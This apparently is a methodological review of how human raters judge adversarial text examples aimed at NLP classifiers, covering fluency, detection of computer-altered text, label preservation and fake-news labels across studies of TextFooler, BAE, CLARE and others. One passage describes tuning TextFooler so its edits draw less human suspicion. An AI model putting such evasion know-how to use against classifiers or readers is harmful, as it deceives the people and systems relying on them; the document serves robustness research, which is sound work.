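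How much it matters that a text looks suspicious depends on who will read it. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then convince its recipient. People who download a pirated PDF may know that somebody altered the file to evade a filter, and not care. Morris and colleagues add that a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework could look very odd in an academic paper.

### Scoring one text or choosing between two

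Raters most often judge fluency by scoring a single sentence from 1 to 5, as in the R&R study. Lei and colleagues instead showed raters two versions of the same Yelp review, one from PLAT and one from a rival attack, and had them pick the one with better fluency and grammar or call them equal.

Against CLARE, PLAT won 33.1% of the answers and lost 34.6%, and the other 32.3% were ties. Lei and colleagues conclude that the two attacks are comparable. But raters clicking at random would also produce an even three-way split, so this result alone can't show that they read the texts carefully. Against MAYA, an attack that paraphrases phrases without regard to the surrounding words, PLAT won 45% of the answers and lost 26%, a gap that random clicking would be unlikely to produce.

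Like a yes-or-no question, a choice between two texts spares the rater from interpreting a scale, but it doesn't measure how fluent either text is. PLAT could beat MAYA whether both read well or both read badly. The comparison also left out the unaltered reviews, so it can't show how much PLAT reduced their fluency.

Raters' preference for the more fluent text also doesn't show whether that text keeps the original meaning. A rater who follows the instructions might well prefer CLARE's version of the restaurant review, which uses "soared", because it is smoother than PLAT's, even though CLARE's version reverses the complaint.

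### With or without the original

Raters who see only the altered text can't tell the attack's errors from the writer's own. Morris and colleagues therefore propose showing raters both the original and the altered text and asking whether the changes introduced grammatical errors. They point out that Jin and colleagues had raters score grammar but never clearly asked this question.

Raters who see the original text use its wording as the standard for judging the replacement, so some may report an error where the new word is merely worse. Showing the original also makes it impossible to test whether raters would suspect tampering, since they already know that one of the two versions has been altered.

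The alternative is to mix unaltered texts in with the adversarial examples, as Jin and colleagues did for fluency, and compare the ratings of the two. Unaltered texts are even more important when raters are asked whether a text has been altered, because people who know that a computer has changed some of the texts will look for signs of it and find some in ordinary writing. The share of originals they wrongly suspect shows how much of their suspicion is unrelated to the attack.

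### Real or computer-altered?

Morris and colleagues ran such a test on Mechanical Turk. They mixed 100 one-sentence film reviews with TextFooler's altered versions, showed workers one text at a time and asked, "Is this text real or computer-altered?" Ten workers judged each text, at 5 cents per answer. The researchers left out longer reviews because they would have taken too long to judge.

The workers were right 69.2% of the time, when guessing would have got them 50%. The full counts are more informative:

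| | Answered "real" | Answered "computer-altered" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 814 | 186 |
| Adversarial examples | 430 | 570 |

Workers called altered texts real 430 times out of 1,000 (43%). When they judged a text to be altered, they were right 570 times out of 756 (75.4%). Overall, they favored the answer "real", choosing it 62.2% of the time although only half the texts were real.

The accuracy figure hides this pattern. Let $h$ be the share of altered texts that raters catch and $f$ the share of originals that they wrongly accuse. When half the texts are altered,

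$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{h + (1 - f)}{2}.$$

In this test $h$ is 0.570 and $f$ is 0.186, which gives an accuracy of 0.692. That accuracy determines only the difference $h - f$, which is 0.384. Raters would have the same accuracy if they caught 38.4% of the altered texts and never flagged an original as altered, or if they caught every altered text but also flagged 61.6% of the originals. An attacker would much prefer the first group, because it misses most altered texts.

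Accuracy is easy to mistake for $h$. The raters caught 57%, for instance, but Tonni and colleagues give the accuracy instead, writing that judges "correctly nominated 69.2% as suspicious".

The 75.4% also depends on half the texts in the experiment being altered. If only one review in 20 on a website were altered, and readers told altered reviews from genuine ones as well as these workers did, they would correctly flag 57 of the 100 altered reviews among 2,000. They would also wrongly flag about 353 of the 1,900 genuine ones, so only about one flagged review in seven would actually be altered.

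Tonni and colleagues reprint some of the votes on individual texts, and these vary a great deal. TextFooler turned "its predictable plot and paper thin supporting characters" into "its predictable conspiring and paper lean favours qualities", and three of the ten workers still called the result real. Half the workers thought a computer had altered the original text of another review, "formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue", and half thought the same of TextFooler's version. Nine in ten thought a third review was real, both before and after "really rather special" was changed to "really rather singular".

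Morris and colleagues suggest treating an example as non-suspicious if the share of judges who say it was altered stays below a limit, but they don't say what the limit should be. It can't be very low, because a limit of 40% would reject the tearjerker review in its original form.

They repeated the test after tightening TextFooler's automatic checks, and accuracy fell to 58.8%. By the formula above, the difference between $h$ and $f$ fell from 38.4 to 17.6 percentage points. If workers still mistook 18.6% of the originals for altered texts, they now recognized only about 36% of the texts that had been altered.

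### Nine attacks and 378 participants

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* used separate questions for fluency, grammar and signs of tampering, and covered nine attacks that replace words. They include TextFooler, FGA (a faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack), and CLARE and BAE, which both take new words from a masked language model. The texts were film reviews from IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes and service reviews from Yelp, none longer than 50 words. Of the 378 participants, 200 came from Prolific and 178 answered advertisements on LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels.

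The questionnaire opened by explaining that a computer-altered text is one in which a program has replaced some words with others. It then had three parts:

1. Participants read ten texts one at a time, five originals and five adversarial examples, with no text appearing in both versions. For each, they chose a positive or negative label, answered whether the text respects grammar rules, rated the clarity of its meaning from 1 to 4, and decided whether it was "written by a human" or "computer-altered". Those who chose "computer-altered" also marked the words that they thought had changed.
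2. Participants read four new adversarial examples, from the four attacks they had not yet met. The form told them how many words had changed in each, and they had to pick exactly that many.
3. Participants saw the same four examples again, now beside their originals, and answered whether the adversarial text introduces grammar errors and how far it preserves the meaning.

Each person thus judged one text from every attack, so a strict or lenient participant affected all nine about equally.

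Participants suspected 60.33% of the adversarial examples and 21.43% of the originals. The researchers treat 21.43% as the target for attacks meant to pass as natural, since people suspect that much ordinary writing anyway. All nine attacks were well above it, ranging from 46.5% for FGA to 68.5% for PSO. The overall result is very similar to that of Morris and colleagues, despite different participants and a wider range of attacks. With equal numbers of originals and adversarial examples, suspicion rates of 60.33% and 21.43% correspond to an accuracy of about 69%.

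Participants also found many of the altered words. In the first part they marked 45.28% of them, counting only the texts they had already judged to be altered. The figure falls to about 27% if the altered texts they believed to be genuine count as zero. In the second part, where they knew the number of changes, they found 52.38%. Picking words at random would have found roughly a quarter, because the attack altered about that share of the text on average. Participants therefore did about twice as well as chance, which is good evidence that the changes are visible.

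Clarity had the strongest link to suspicion. The average clarity score was 3.44 for originals and 2.60 for adversarial examples. Participants suspected 86.8% of the adversarial examples whose meaning they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those rated "barely clear", 56.7% of those rated "almost clear" and 25.5% of those rated "very clear". The last rate was barely higher than the rate for originals, so clear meaning appears to matter most for an attack designed to escape notice.

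The comparison between attacks is less reliable, because the researchers grouped the adversarial examples by the share of words changed, in bands of five percentage points up to 40%, and sampled from every band. Participants were more suspicious of texts with a larger share of changed words. FGA never changes more than 20% of the words, so its texts had an advantage over those of attacks without such a cap. The cap doesn't fully explain FGA's low score, since IGA has the same cap and participants suspected 59.1% of its texts.

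Because of the sampling, the texts also don't represent what each attack normally produces. About 63% of the first-part answers on TextFooler were about texts with more than a quarter of their words changed, whereas Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words on average to fool BERT on film reviews. The 61.5% suspicion rate for TextFooler is therefore probably somewhat too high for its usual output, though it may not be far off, since the workers in the earlier test suspected 57%.

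### Were the grammar answers coded backwards?

The paper reports the strange finding that participants were less likely to suspect texts in which they saw grammar errors. They suspected 44.6% of the adversarial examples in which they saw errors, 73.0% of those in which they saw none, and 63.6% of those they weren't sure about. The paper concludes that grammar is not a relevant criterion for whether a text looks natural.

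The question on the form, however, was "Does the text respect grammar rules?", so "yes" means that the grammar is fine. The results table has columns headed "Yes", "No" and "Not sure", and the paper takes "yes" to mean that there are errors. If the columns hold the answers to the question on the form, participants suspected 44.6% of the texts they judged grammatical and 73.0% of those they judged ungrammatical, as one would expect.

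The ranking of the attacks fits the same explanation. When participants saw a text alone, CLARE supposedly had the highest share of texts with errors (53.8%) and BERTAttack, another attack based on a masked language model, the lowest (23.7%). When they also saw the originals and judged whether the attack had added errors, CLARE had the lowest share (16.4%) and BERTAttack the highest (55.4%). Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two shares is about −0.91. BERTAttack's figures are especially hard to accept, since any text with added errors also counts as a text with errors. If 53.8% and 23.7% are instead the shares of texts with good grammar, CLARE does best in both parts and BERTAttack worst.

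A third oddity is that participants reported fewer errors in texts with more altered words, while an automatic grammar checker found more errors in those texts. This too makes sense if the participants were reporting good grammar instead of errors.

As another explanation, the paper suggests that people's idea of a grammar mistake differs from a grammar checker's. It also warns against comparing the figures for errors present and errors added, because they come from different texts. But the two rankings are almost reversed. Since both parts used the same nine attacks, chance differences between the texts should make the rankings less alike but are unlikely to have almost reversed them.

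The other published percentages allow a rough reconstruction. The paper reports that 38.9% of adversarial examples contained errors. If this is really the share that respected the rules, then for the overall suspicion rate to be 60.33%, about 44% of the examples must have broken the rules, with participants unsure about the remaining 17%. The 44% would be slightly above the 40.6% in which participants thought the attack had added errors, as it should be.

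All this is an inference from the form and the tables. The researchers published the participants' answers, which should show whether it is right. The quickest check would be to compare the originals with the adversarial examples. If the originals appear to have more errors, the coding is reversed. Until someone checks, it would be unwise to cite the study as evidence that bad grammar doesn't arouse suspicion. The question about added errors doesn't have this problem, because "yes" there means that the attack introduced errors.

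### Degrees of suspicion

Both studies made raters choose between two answers, so a reader with a slight doubt and one who is certain count the same. Tonni and colleagues replaced the choice with a five-point scale:

- 1: very confident that a human wrote the text and no computer altered it
- 2: probably written by a human, with no computer alteration
- 3: uncertain
- 4: probably altered by a computer
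- 5: very confident that a computer altered it

The study used 603 one-sentence film reviews, each in its original form and in four altered versions. TextFooler, BAE and Alzantot and colleagues' attack each produced one version by replacing words, and the Pruthi attack produced the fourth by adding typing errors. Mechanical Turk workers saw one sentence at a time and never saw two versions of the same one. Most sentences were rated by one person, but for 63 of the reviews, three people rated every version.

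| | Average score | Scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 2.05 | 17% |
| Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 2.23 | 22% |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% |
| Pruthi | 2.55 | 30% |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% |

Even BAE's average is on the human side of 3. The scores for TextFooler and for Alzantot and colleagues' attack did not differ significantly from those for the originals, though the differences were close to significance ($p$ between 0.06 and 0.07).

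Raters were more suspicious of the typing errors than of TextFooler's synonyms. This is surprising because people often make typos, and Tonni and colleagues suggest that a reader might forgive "gaced". The instructions may partly explain the result. Workers read in them that a computer had altered some of the sentences through "changes in characters, words, etc.", which could lead a worker to treat a missing letter as a sign of tampering.

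To compare these scores with the earlier yes-or-no results, one has to decide which of them count as suspicion. Tonni and colleagues tried two cut-offs:

| Study | Adversarial examples suspected | Originals suspected | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 57.0% | 18.6% | 38.4 |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | 60.3% | 21.4% | 38.9 |
| Tonni and colleagues, scores of 4 and 5 | 27.0% | 17.1% | 9.9 |
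| Tonni and colleagues, scores of 2 to 5 | 70.6% | 61.2% | 9.4 |

They call the result of the stricter cut-off "ridiculously low" and note that counting every score above 1 agrees better with the earlier study. That is true for adversarial examples, but it also counts 61.2% of the originals as suspicious, almost three times the earlier figure. The last column is a fairer comparison and hardly depends on the cut-off. It shows that these raters were much worse than the earlier ones at telling altered texts from unaltered ones.

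The five-point scale can't easily explain this. A worker who chose 2, "probably written by a human", would presumably have answered "real" if the only options had been "real" and "computer-altered". Even if everyone who chose 3 had answered "computer-altered", the share of adversarial examples judged altered would rise only to 36%. The cause is probably the raters, the instructions or the texts. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* sampled its texts by edit size, which may have made them easier to spot, but that explanation doesn't apply to the test by Morris and colleagues, which also used TextFooler on one-sentence film reviews.

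The ranking of the attacks also changed. In the earlier questionnaire, participants suspected TextFooler's texts (61.5%) more often than BAE's (50.6%). Tonni and colleagues found the reverse and say they don't know why.

Raters often disagreed about individual sentences. Of the 315 sentences with three raters, only 43 got the same score from all three. On average, scores were 0.61 of a point from the median. Random scores with the same overall distribution as the workers' would average about 0.70, so the workers agreed only slightly more than chance would produce. They agreed best on originals (an average distance of 0.50) and worst on BAE's texts (0.71). Carelessness among the crowdworkers doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because three colleagues of the researchers, all native English speakers, agreed no better on a smaller sample (0.65).

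Because raters agreed so little, a single rating is weak evidence about a sentence. Averages over hundreds of sentences are more useful, but they too can shift with the instructions. In the first survey, workers didn't know that four in five sentences were altered. For a second survey of 750 ratings, Tonni and colleagues added a line to the instructions saying that altered sentences outnumbered real ones. The average for adversarial examples rose from 2.42 to 2.64, and the average for originals rose from 2.05 to 2.42, so unaltered reviews now looked as suspicious as altered ones had before. Tonni and colleagues emphasise that originals still scored lowest and that Pruthi and BAE still scored highest, so the ranking is more robust than the scores.

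They also tested whether an attack could use such ratings to attract less suspicion. They trained a program to predict the scores and made TextFooler reject any candidate text with a predicted score above 2.5. They then picked 23 reviews on which ordinary TextFooler had done badly by the program's estimate, and showed five workers the old and new altered versions of each. The workers were asked which version a human had written, and the majority chose the new one for 18 reviews and the old one for 5, a split unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.01$). When workers rated the texts singly, the average suspicion score was 2.26 for the new versions and 2.61 for the old. The improvement applies only to texts that had looked unusually bad to begin with, and it brought them roughly into line with TextFooler's average of 2.24.

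## How do raters judge whether the label has survived?

Researchers ask raters about the label in three ways. Some researchers tell raters the original text's class and ask whether the altered text still fits it. Others have raters pick a label without telling them the original one. A few ask for a score, for instance from very negative to very positive, and convert it into a label. The choice of method can change whether the same altered text counts as having kept its label.

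### Naming the class

In *R&R*, raters judged whether an altered sentence fitted the original sentence's label. This method is quick and suits tasks with many classes. For example, one of the paper's datasets sorts questions into six types, and raters choosing among them would first have to learn all six definitions.

The drawback is that the question suggests an answer. If the label shown on the form is "negative", a rater who is unsure about "just memorable" may read it as criticism and agree. Without the hint, the same rater might choose "positive". Hurried raters may also agree with whatever label is shown, because objecting takes more thought. Both tendencies would raise the label-match score.

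Researchers could measure the second habit by naming the original's class to half of the raters and the opposite class to the other half. Suppose that a share $b$ of the answers is automatic agreement, and that a share $p$ of the considered answers favors the original's class. In a two-class task, the rates of agreement with the original's class and with the opposite class are

$$Y_1 = b + (1-b)p \quad\text{and}\quad Y_2 = b + (1-b)(1-p),$$

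which add up to $1 + b$. If 80% of raters agreed that some texts were negative, and 40% of a comparable group agreed that the same texts were positive, then 20% of the answers were automatic. Only 75% of the considered answers would favor "negative", so the figure of 80% would be 5 points too high.

Lei and colleagues also named the class, but they asked whether the edits changed it instead of whether the text fit it. Their 60 volunteers saw a Yelp review with its sentiment stated, then an altered version with the changes in bold, and answered whether any modifications "FLIP the original sentiment of the modified part". A "yes" counts against the attack, so raters who tend to agree would lower its score. By this measure, the label survived in 77.1% of the answers for PLAT, 53.5% for MAYA and 49.8% for CLARE. PLAT had an advantage because it rejects replacement phrases that are more typical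 of reviews with the opposite label.

The words "of the modified part" can lead raters to report a flip when the sentiment of the whole text has not changed. One review in the paper begins "I love this place" and goes on to praise the burgers, the owner and the fresh food. CLARE changes that first "love" to "hate" and nothing else. A rater who follows the wording has to report a flip, but would probably still call the whole review positive. The classifier labels the whole review, so its label should be judged against the sentiment of the whole review. The question can also miss changes that weaken the sentiment without reversing it. MAYA's version begins "I know this place", which removes some of the praise.

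The volunteers' answers show why raters need separate questions about label and meaning. PLAT and CLARE had similar scores for preserving meaning (39.8% and 33.3%), but PLAT scored 27 points higher on preserving the label. If the volunteers judged the sentiment intact whenever they judged the meaning intact, then they also judged the sentiment intact in about 62% of the remaining answers for PLAT, but only 25% for CLARE.

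### Asking without a hint

If raters choose the label themselves, the form doesn't show them the expected answer. Researchers can then have raters label the original texts in the same way to measure how often they mislabel unaltered text.

Meng and Wattenhofer took 100 adversarial examples and their originals from each of two datasets, had five workers label each text, and used the majority label. On IMDB film reviews, the majority label was correct for 92% of the originals and 90% of the adversarial examples. On AG's News, it was correct for 90% and 81%, respectively.

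Some of the errors on news may come from the scoring. The news items have four possible labels, so five answers can split two, two and one. Meng and Wattenhofer counted a text without a majority as wrong. Film reviews have only two labels, so five raters always produce a majority. Some news items are also ambiguous before anyone alters them. One original reports that a spammer got nine years in prison. Its correct label is science and technology, but a reader could argue for world news.

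Majority voting can also hide damage. If five raters were each right 90% of the time, independently of one another, the majority would be right 99% of the time. If an attack lowered each rater's accuracy to 80%, the majority would still be right 94% of the time, so a 10-point loss would look like a 5-point loss. Real raters tend to mislabel the same texts, which makes the effect smaller, but a text still counts as fully preserved when only three of the five raters label it correctly.

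In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, the volunteers' labels matched the dataset's for 77% of the altered news items, but the paper doesn't report how often they matched for the originals. In Meng and Wattenhofer's study, the raters' majority label differed from the dataset's for a tenth of the original news items. If the same were true of these volunteers, the attack would account for about 13 of the 23 percentage points of disagreement.

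The largest test of this kind is in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, which counted every answer separately. Overall, 71.86% of answers were correct for adversarial examples and 88.78% for originals, but the results differed greatly between the nine attacks. The last column of the table shows how well participants thought each attack had preserved the meaning when they later saw examples beside their originals.

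| Attack | Correct label | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.7 |

The first four attacks did not differ significantly from the originals, so the study found no clear evidence that they had changed the label. BAE and CLARE scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Both rely on a masked language model, which can give "soared" as high a probability as "plummeted" in the same gap in a restaurant review.

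### The missing 28%

Participants gave the wrong label to the other 28.14% of the adversarial examples. The researchers conclude that the attacks changed how people understood these texts. But participants also gave the wrong label to 11.22% of the original texts, so the attacks can't have caused all the errors on the adversarial examples.

Some of those errors must be rater mistakes, but in other cases the dataset's label may be wrong. For example, a Yelp customer can award four stars, which makes the label positive, and then spend a short review complaining about the parking. A reader who calls that review negative has understood it, and would probably call its altered version negative too. Subtracting the error rate on the original texts from the rate on the altered texts leaves about 17 percentage points attributable to the attacks, before any finer correction for rater error.

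Even those 17 points needn't all be texts whose sentiment has reversed. The form had no "cannot tell" option, so participants who couldn't make out the sentiment had to guess, and about half of their guesses would have been wrong. If $c$ is the share of texts whose sentiment has reversed and $u$ the share whose sentiment has become unclear, then, ignoring other errors,

$$\text{share labelled wrongly} = c + \frac{u}{2}.$$

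For CLARE, that share is 44.6%. The attack may have reversed the sentiment of 44.6% of its texts, or it may have made 89.2% of them impossible to judge. Reversal probably accounts for most of the share, because participants gave CLARE's texts an average clarity score of 2.88 out of 4, the second highest of the nine attacks, so most of them can't have been gibberish. PWWS had the lowest clarity score, 2.26, but participants still chose the correct label for about three-quarters of its texts.

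### Grading the sentiment

*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* tested whether people could make valid examples that programs could not. The researchers recruited 43 Mechanical Turk workers, who each completed practice tasks and then altered four IMDB film reviews by hand. Workers could swap single words but not add or delete any, and the researchers told them to preserve meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed its new prediction after every round of changes. Technical errors spoiled two submissions, and the workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of the remaining 170 reviews. The researchers also ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews.

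Separate raters from Prolific then judged the resulting texts. One group of 120 scored sentiment from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and another 120 scored naturalness from 1 to 5. Each person rated 30 texts, and each text received 3.55 ratings on average. The researchers called a text negative if its mean sentiment rating was below 3.0 and positive if it was above. The label had survived if this result matched the dataset's label. The table covers only examples that fooled the classifier.

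| Who made the examples | Label survived | Average shift in sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 58% | 1.15 |
| TextFooler | 93% | 0.28 |
| Genetic attack | 86% | 0.33 |
| BAE | 82% | 0.29 |
| PSO | 82% | 0.47 |

The workers' unsuccessful attempts help to explain the low figure of 58%. When a worker failed to fool the classifier, the review kept its sentiment 90% of the time, so edits that changed the classifier's prediction were much more likely to have changed the raters' verdict too. Workers could see the prediction on screen, and the easiest way to turn "negative" into "positive" was probably to make the review more positive, despite the instructions, which made the new prediction correct.

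Among the successful examples that had kept their sentiment, naturalness fell by 0.50 points for the workers' examples and 0.67 points for TextFooler's, a difference that was not significant.

To check the raters, the researchers compared their mean sentiment scores for the unaltered reviews with the dataset's labels and found a correlation of 0.89. That is high, but it isn't an accuracy, and the paper doesn't report how many originals fell on the correct side of 3.0. A rough conversion is possible if positive and negative reviews are equally common and their scores spread equally widely. Let the two groups' average scores lie a distance $d$ on either side of the cut, and let $s$ be the standard deviation within each group. Then

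$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + s^2}}.$$

A correlation of 0.89 gives $d/s \approx 1.95$. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 97% of the originals would get the correct label. Rater error would then explain only about 3 of the 42 points that the workers' examples lost, and TextFooler's 93% would be about 4 points below the score for unaltered reviews.

A graded score contains more information than a choice between two labels, but cutting the scale at 3.0 discards much of that information. A review that moves from 1.2 to 2.8 keeps its label even though most of its hostility has gone. One that moves from 2.8 to 3.2 changes label, although three or four raters could produce that shift by chance. The average shifts in the table recover some of the lost information, showing that the workers' successful edits moved a review by more than a quarter of the scale's length on average.

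### What is a doubtful answer worth?

The researchers left out 80 texts whose mean sentiment score was exactly 3.0. Such means are common with so few raters, since scores of 2, 3 and 4 average to 3.0. The researchers don't report which attacks these texts came from, which could affect the results. The workers saw about 83 successful examples. If ten of these had a mean of 3.0, the 58% would apply to the remaining 73, and only about 51% of all the successful examples would have clearly kept their label.

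Other studies treat doubtful texts differently. To see how much this matters, suppose that 70 of 100 altered texts clearly keep their label, 10 clearly reverse it, and readers can't tell with the other 20.

| Treatment of the 20 doubtful texts | Example | Label survival |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | Meng and Wattenhofer, for news items without a majority | 70% |
| Give them half a mark | *R&R* | 80% |
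| Make raters guess | *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | about 80% |
| Leave them out | *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* | 88% |

Counting doubtful texts as wrong best fits the definition of a valid example, because a text that no longer has a clear label has not kept its old one. This is fair only if the same rule applies to the original texts, since some of them are doubtful too. Leaving doubtful texts out is harder to defend, because an attack could then score higher by making texts with reversed labels unintelligible. Reporting kept, reversed and doubtful labels separately would let readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

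### One attack, five results

TextFooler is the attack with the most label ratings, and its results range from excellent to poor.

| Study | Texts | Label survival |
|---|---|---|
| *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* | long film reviews | 93% |
| Jin and colleagues | one-sentence film reviews | 92% |
| *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* | film and service reviews of up to 50 words | 85.9% |
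| Jin and colleagues | SNLI sentence pairs | 85% |
| *R&R* | hate speech, 23 words on average | 0.46, with half marks |

A label survives word changes more easily in a long text, because a review that states its verdict many times can still be clear after one of those statements is changed. In one film review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", and the classifier switched to "positive". Every rater still called the altered review very negative, giving it a mean rating of 1.0. The rest of the review presumably left them no doubt, whereas the same swap would have made a one-sentence review positive.

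Text length seems to matter more for attacks with less careful word selection. Under the same default settings, BAE preserved the label in 82% of long reviews but only 55.4% of short ones, and PSO fell from 82% to 63.5%. FGA, the version of the genetic attack also used in the study of long reviews, went from 86% to 84.2%. Larger edits alone are unlikely to explain BAE's drop, since the study of short texts found no correlation between the share of words changed and the share of correct labels.

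The question format may explain much of the gap between TextFooler's 93% and 85.9%. The higher figure comes from averaged ratings, where one careless answer usually makes no difference, while the lower one counts every answer. The two results are nearly the same when compared with those for unaltered text. TextFooler was 2.9 points below the originals on short reviews and, by the rough conversion above, about 4 points below on long reviews.

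The SNLI pairs are also harder because a small change to either sentence can break the relation between them. Lei and colleagues print an example from MultiNLI. In the first sentence, a car owner says he will have to "do something sooner or later". The second says he might have to do some work on the car, which follows from the first. After TextFooler changes the phrase to "do nothings shortly or later", the second sentence no longer follows.

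Hate speech has the lowest score, although the similarity filter was very strict. *R&R* accepted an adversarial example only if its sentence-encoder similarity to the original was above 0.95. Under this rule, TextFooler fooled BERT on 26.0% of one-sentence film reviews, compared with 86.6% in Jin and colleagues' test. The paper's automatic measures rest on the assumption that high similarity implies a preserved label. But on hate speech, TextFooler's label match was only 0.46, even though its average similarity was at least 0.97 for all three classifiers. Replacing one slur in a 23-word post can remove the hate while the other 22 words keep the similarity high.

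### When competent readers disagree

Hate speech labels also depend partly on each reader's definition of hate speech, whereas film reviewers usually say whether they liked the film. One reader may count any slur, while another asks whether the writer is attacking a group, quoting somebody or joking with a friend. Both can understand every word and give different labels without either being mistaken. The dataset's label reflects its annotators' definition, so new raters who reject that label for the altered post might have rejected it for the original too.

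Disagreement between raters and annotators about what counts as hate speech probably isn't the main cause of TextFooler's score of 0.46. If it were, CLARE should also have scored low, but it scored 0.81 on the same dataset with raters from the same pool. Without ratings of the original texts, though, there is no way to tell how much of CLARE's 0.19 shortfall from a perfect score comes from the attack.

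A single label per text is a poor summary when readers disagree. Suppose 55% of readers call an original post hateful and 45% call the altered version hateful. The majority label has changed, although the share has moved by only 10 points. If another post falls from 95% to 55%, its majority label stays the same despite a shift four times as large. Reporting the share of readers who choose each label, before and after the attack, would show both shifts.

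Researchers could also have the same people judge both versions, with enough other posts in between that they are unlikely to remember the first. Each rater would apply their own idea of hate speech to both texts, so the number who change their answer would measure the edit's effect. Printing a definition on the form would also reduce disagreement, but the result would show only whether the label survives under that definition.

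## What happens when raters cannot tell the correct label, as with fake news?

Raters can usually tell from a film review whether its writer liked the film, but whether a news report is true depends on events outside the text, and an invented report can read as smoothly as an accurate one. *R&R* has no label-match scores for its fake-news dataset, on the grounds that identifying fake news is "too challenging for Turkers", the workers on Mechanical Turk.

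If the label is about truth, a small edit to a true report can also change the correct label. Suppose an attack changes "nine years in prison" to "ten years in prison" in an accurate court report. The new version is fluent and means almost the same, but it is false, and only a reader who knows the case would notice. Edits rarely make a false report true, because altering a detail of an invented story nearly always produces another invented story.

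### What the label records

The fake-news dataset in *R&R* comes from *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features*, for which Yang, Mukherjee and Dragut (2017) collected about 16,000 articles from 14 websites that openly call themselves satirical, such as The Onion. They added about 169,000 articles from Google News and major outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. They labelled each article by its source, so nobody had to judge the texts one by one. They left out websites that mix true, fake and satirical news, because labelling those articles would have required experts.

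In this dataset, "fake" means "from a satire site", so raters who judge whether a sentence is true are not judging what the label records. For example, one sentence in *R&R* describes Evan Dolmer, bassist of the jazz band Unexpected Corn, failing to explain the 5/4 time signature to his girlfriend. A fact-checker would struggle to prove that this conversation never happened, but a regular reader of The Onion might recognise the joke at once. Raters may therefore find it much easier to tell whether a sentence is satire than whether it is true, but *R&R* does not report human accuracy on either question.

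The raters would also have had little evidence to judge from, because *R&R* used only the first sentence of each article, about 30 words on average. The full satirical articles average 587 words, and Yang and colleagues observe that the satirical cues tend to appear in certain paragraphs, so an opening that imitates a news report may contain none. Some first sentences do reveal the source, since the three classifiers in *R&R* labelled between 72.4% and 81.2% of them correctly, but those classifiers had trained on the dataset, which a crowdworker would not have done.

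If a label is based on an article's source, strictly speaking every altered version keeps it, because no edit can change where the article came from. For label preservation to be a meaningful test, researchers have to decide what else the text must keep, such as its satirical tone or the falsehood of its claims.

Other misinformation datasets define their labels differently. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on misinformation classifiers. Each of its four tasks uses the labels "credible" and "non-credible".

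| Task | What makes a text non-credible | What a rater would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | Journalists rated its source as hyperpartisan | The source, or the typical style of such sources |
| Propaganda | Professional annotators marked a propaganda technique in the sentence | The list of techniques |
| Fact-checking | The evidence included in the text refutes the claim | Nothing more |
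| Rumours | The thread starts with a post that has no reliable source | What reliable sources had confirmed at the time |

Knowing the truth can even lead a rater to the wrong answer. One of the rumour threads begins with unconfirmed reports that the suspects in the 2015 attack on the magazine Charlie Hebdo had been killed. The dataset's label is "non-credible", but police did kill the suspects, so a well-informed rater today might call the post true and be marked wrong.

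### How far do readers agree about fake news?

Researchers who build fake-news datasets often have several people label the same article and then report kappa, a measure of inter-rater agreement that corrects for chance. If $A_o$ is the share of answers that match and $A_e$ the share that would match by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Complete agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

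In *POLygraph*, Dzienisiewicz, Graliński and colleagues (2024) describe a pilot of a Polish dataset in which two annotators labelled each of 998 press articles as "fake news", "truth" or "unknown". Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.421. The researchers consider values of 0.3 to 0.4 normal for this kind of work and cite a kappa of 0.39 for the truth labels in RumourEval 2019, a competition on online rumours.

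Highly educated readers don't seem to do much better. In *A Multi-Label Dataset of French Fake News* (Icard, Maine and colleagues, 2024), eight annotators applied 11 labels to 100 articles from French outlets with a reputation for unreliability. All eight had higher degrees, and the study's designers were among them. The average kappa was 0.47, but this covers all 11 labels, including easy ones such as whether the article reports any fact. For the label "Fake News" alone, at least 80% of the annotators gave the same answer on an average article. If each had applied the label at random, at the group's average rate, the figure would have been about 67%.

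Icard and colleagues define false information as at least one false fact, while their definition of fake news also includes exaggeration. Their annotators applied "Fake News" to 38% of the articles on average, but "False Information" to only 23% of the same articles. The share of articles judged fake therefore depends on which of these two reasonable definitions raters use. Raters who are asked "Is this fake?" without a definition each have to choose their own.

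None of these figures measures accuracy, and it takes strong assumptions to get from agreement to accuracy. If two raters are each right with probability $p$, make their mistakes independently and see equal numbers of true and fake articles, then

$$\kappa = (2p-1)^2.$$

A kappa of 0.42 would then mean that each rater was right about 82% of the time. If only 12% of the articles were fake, as among the Polish articles that received a label, the same kappa would mean about 90%. Both estimates leave out the answer "unknown". They are also too high if a convincing fake tends to fool both raters, because a shared mistake counts as agreement.

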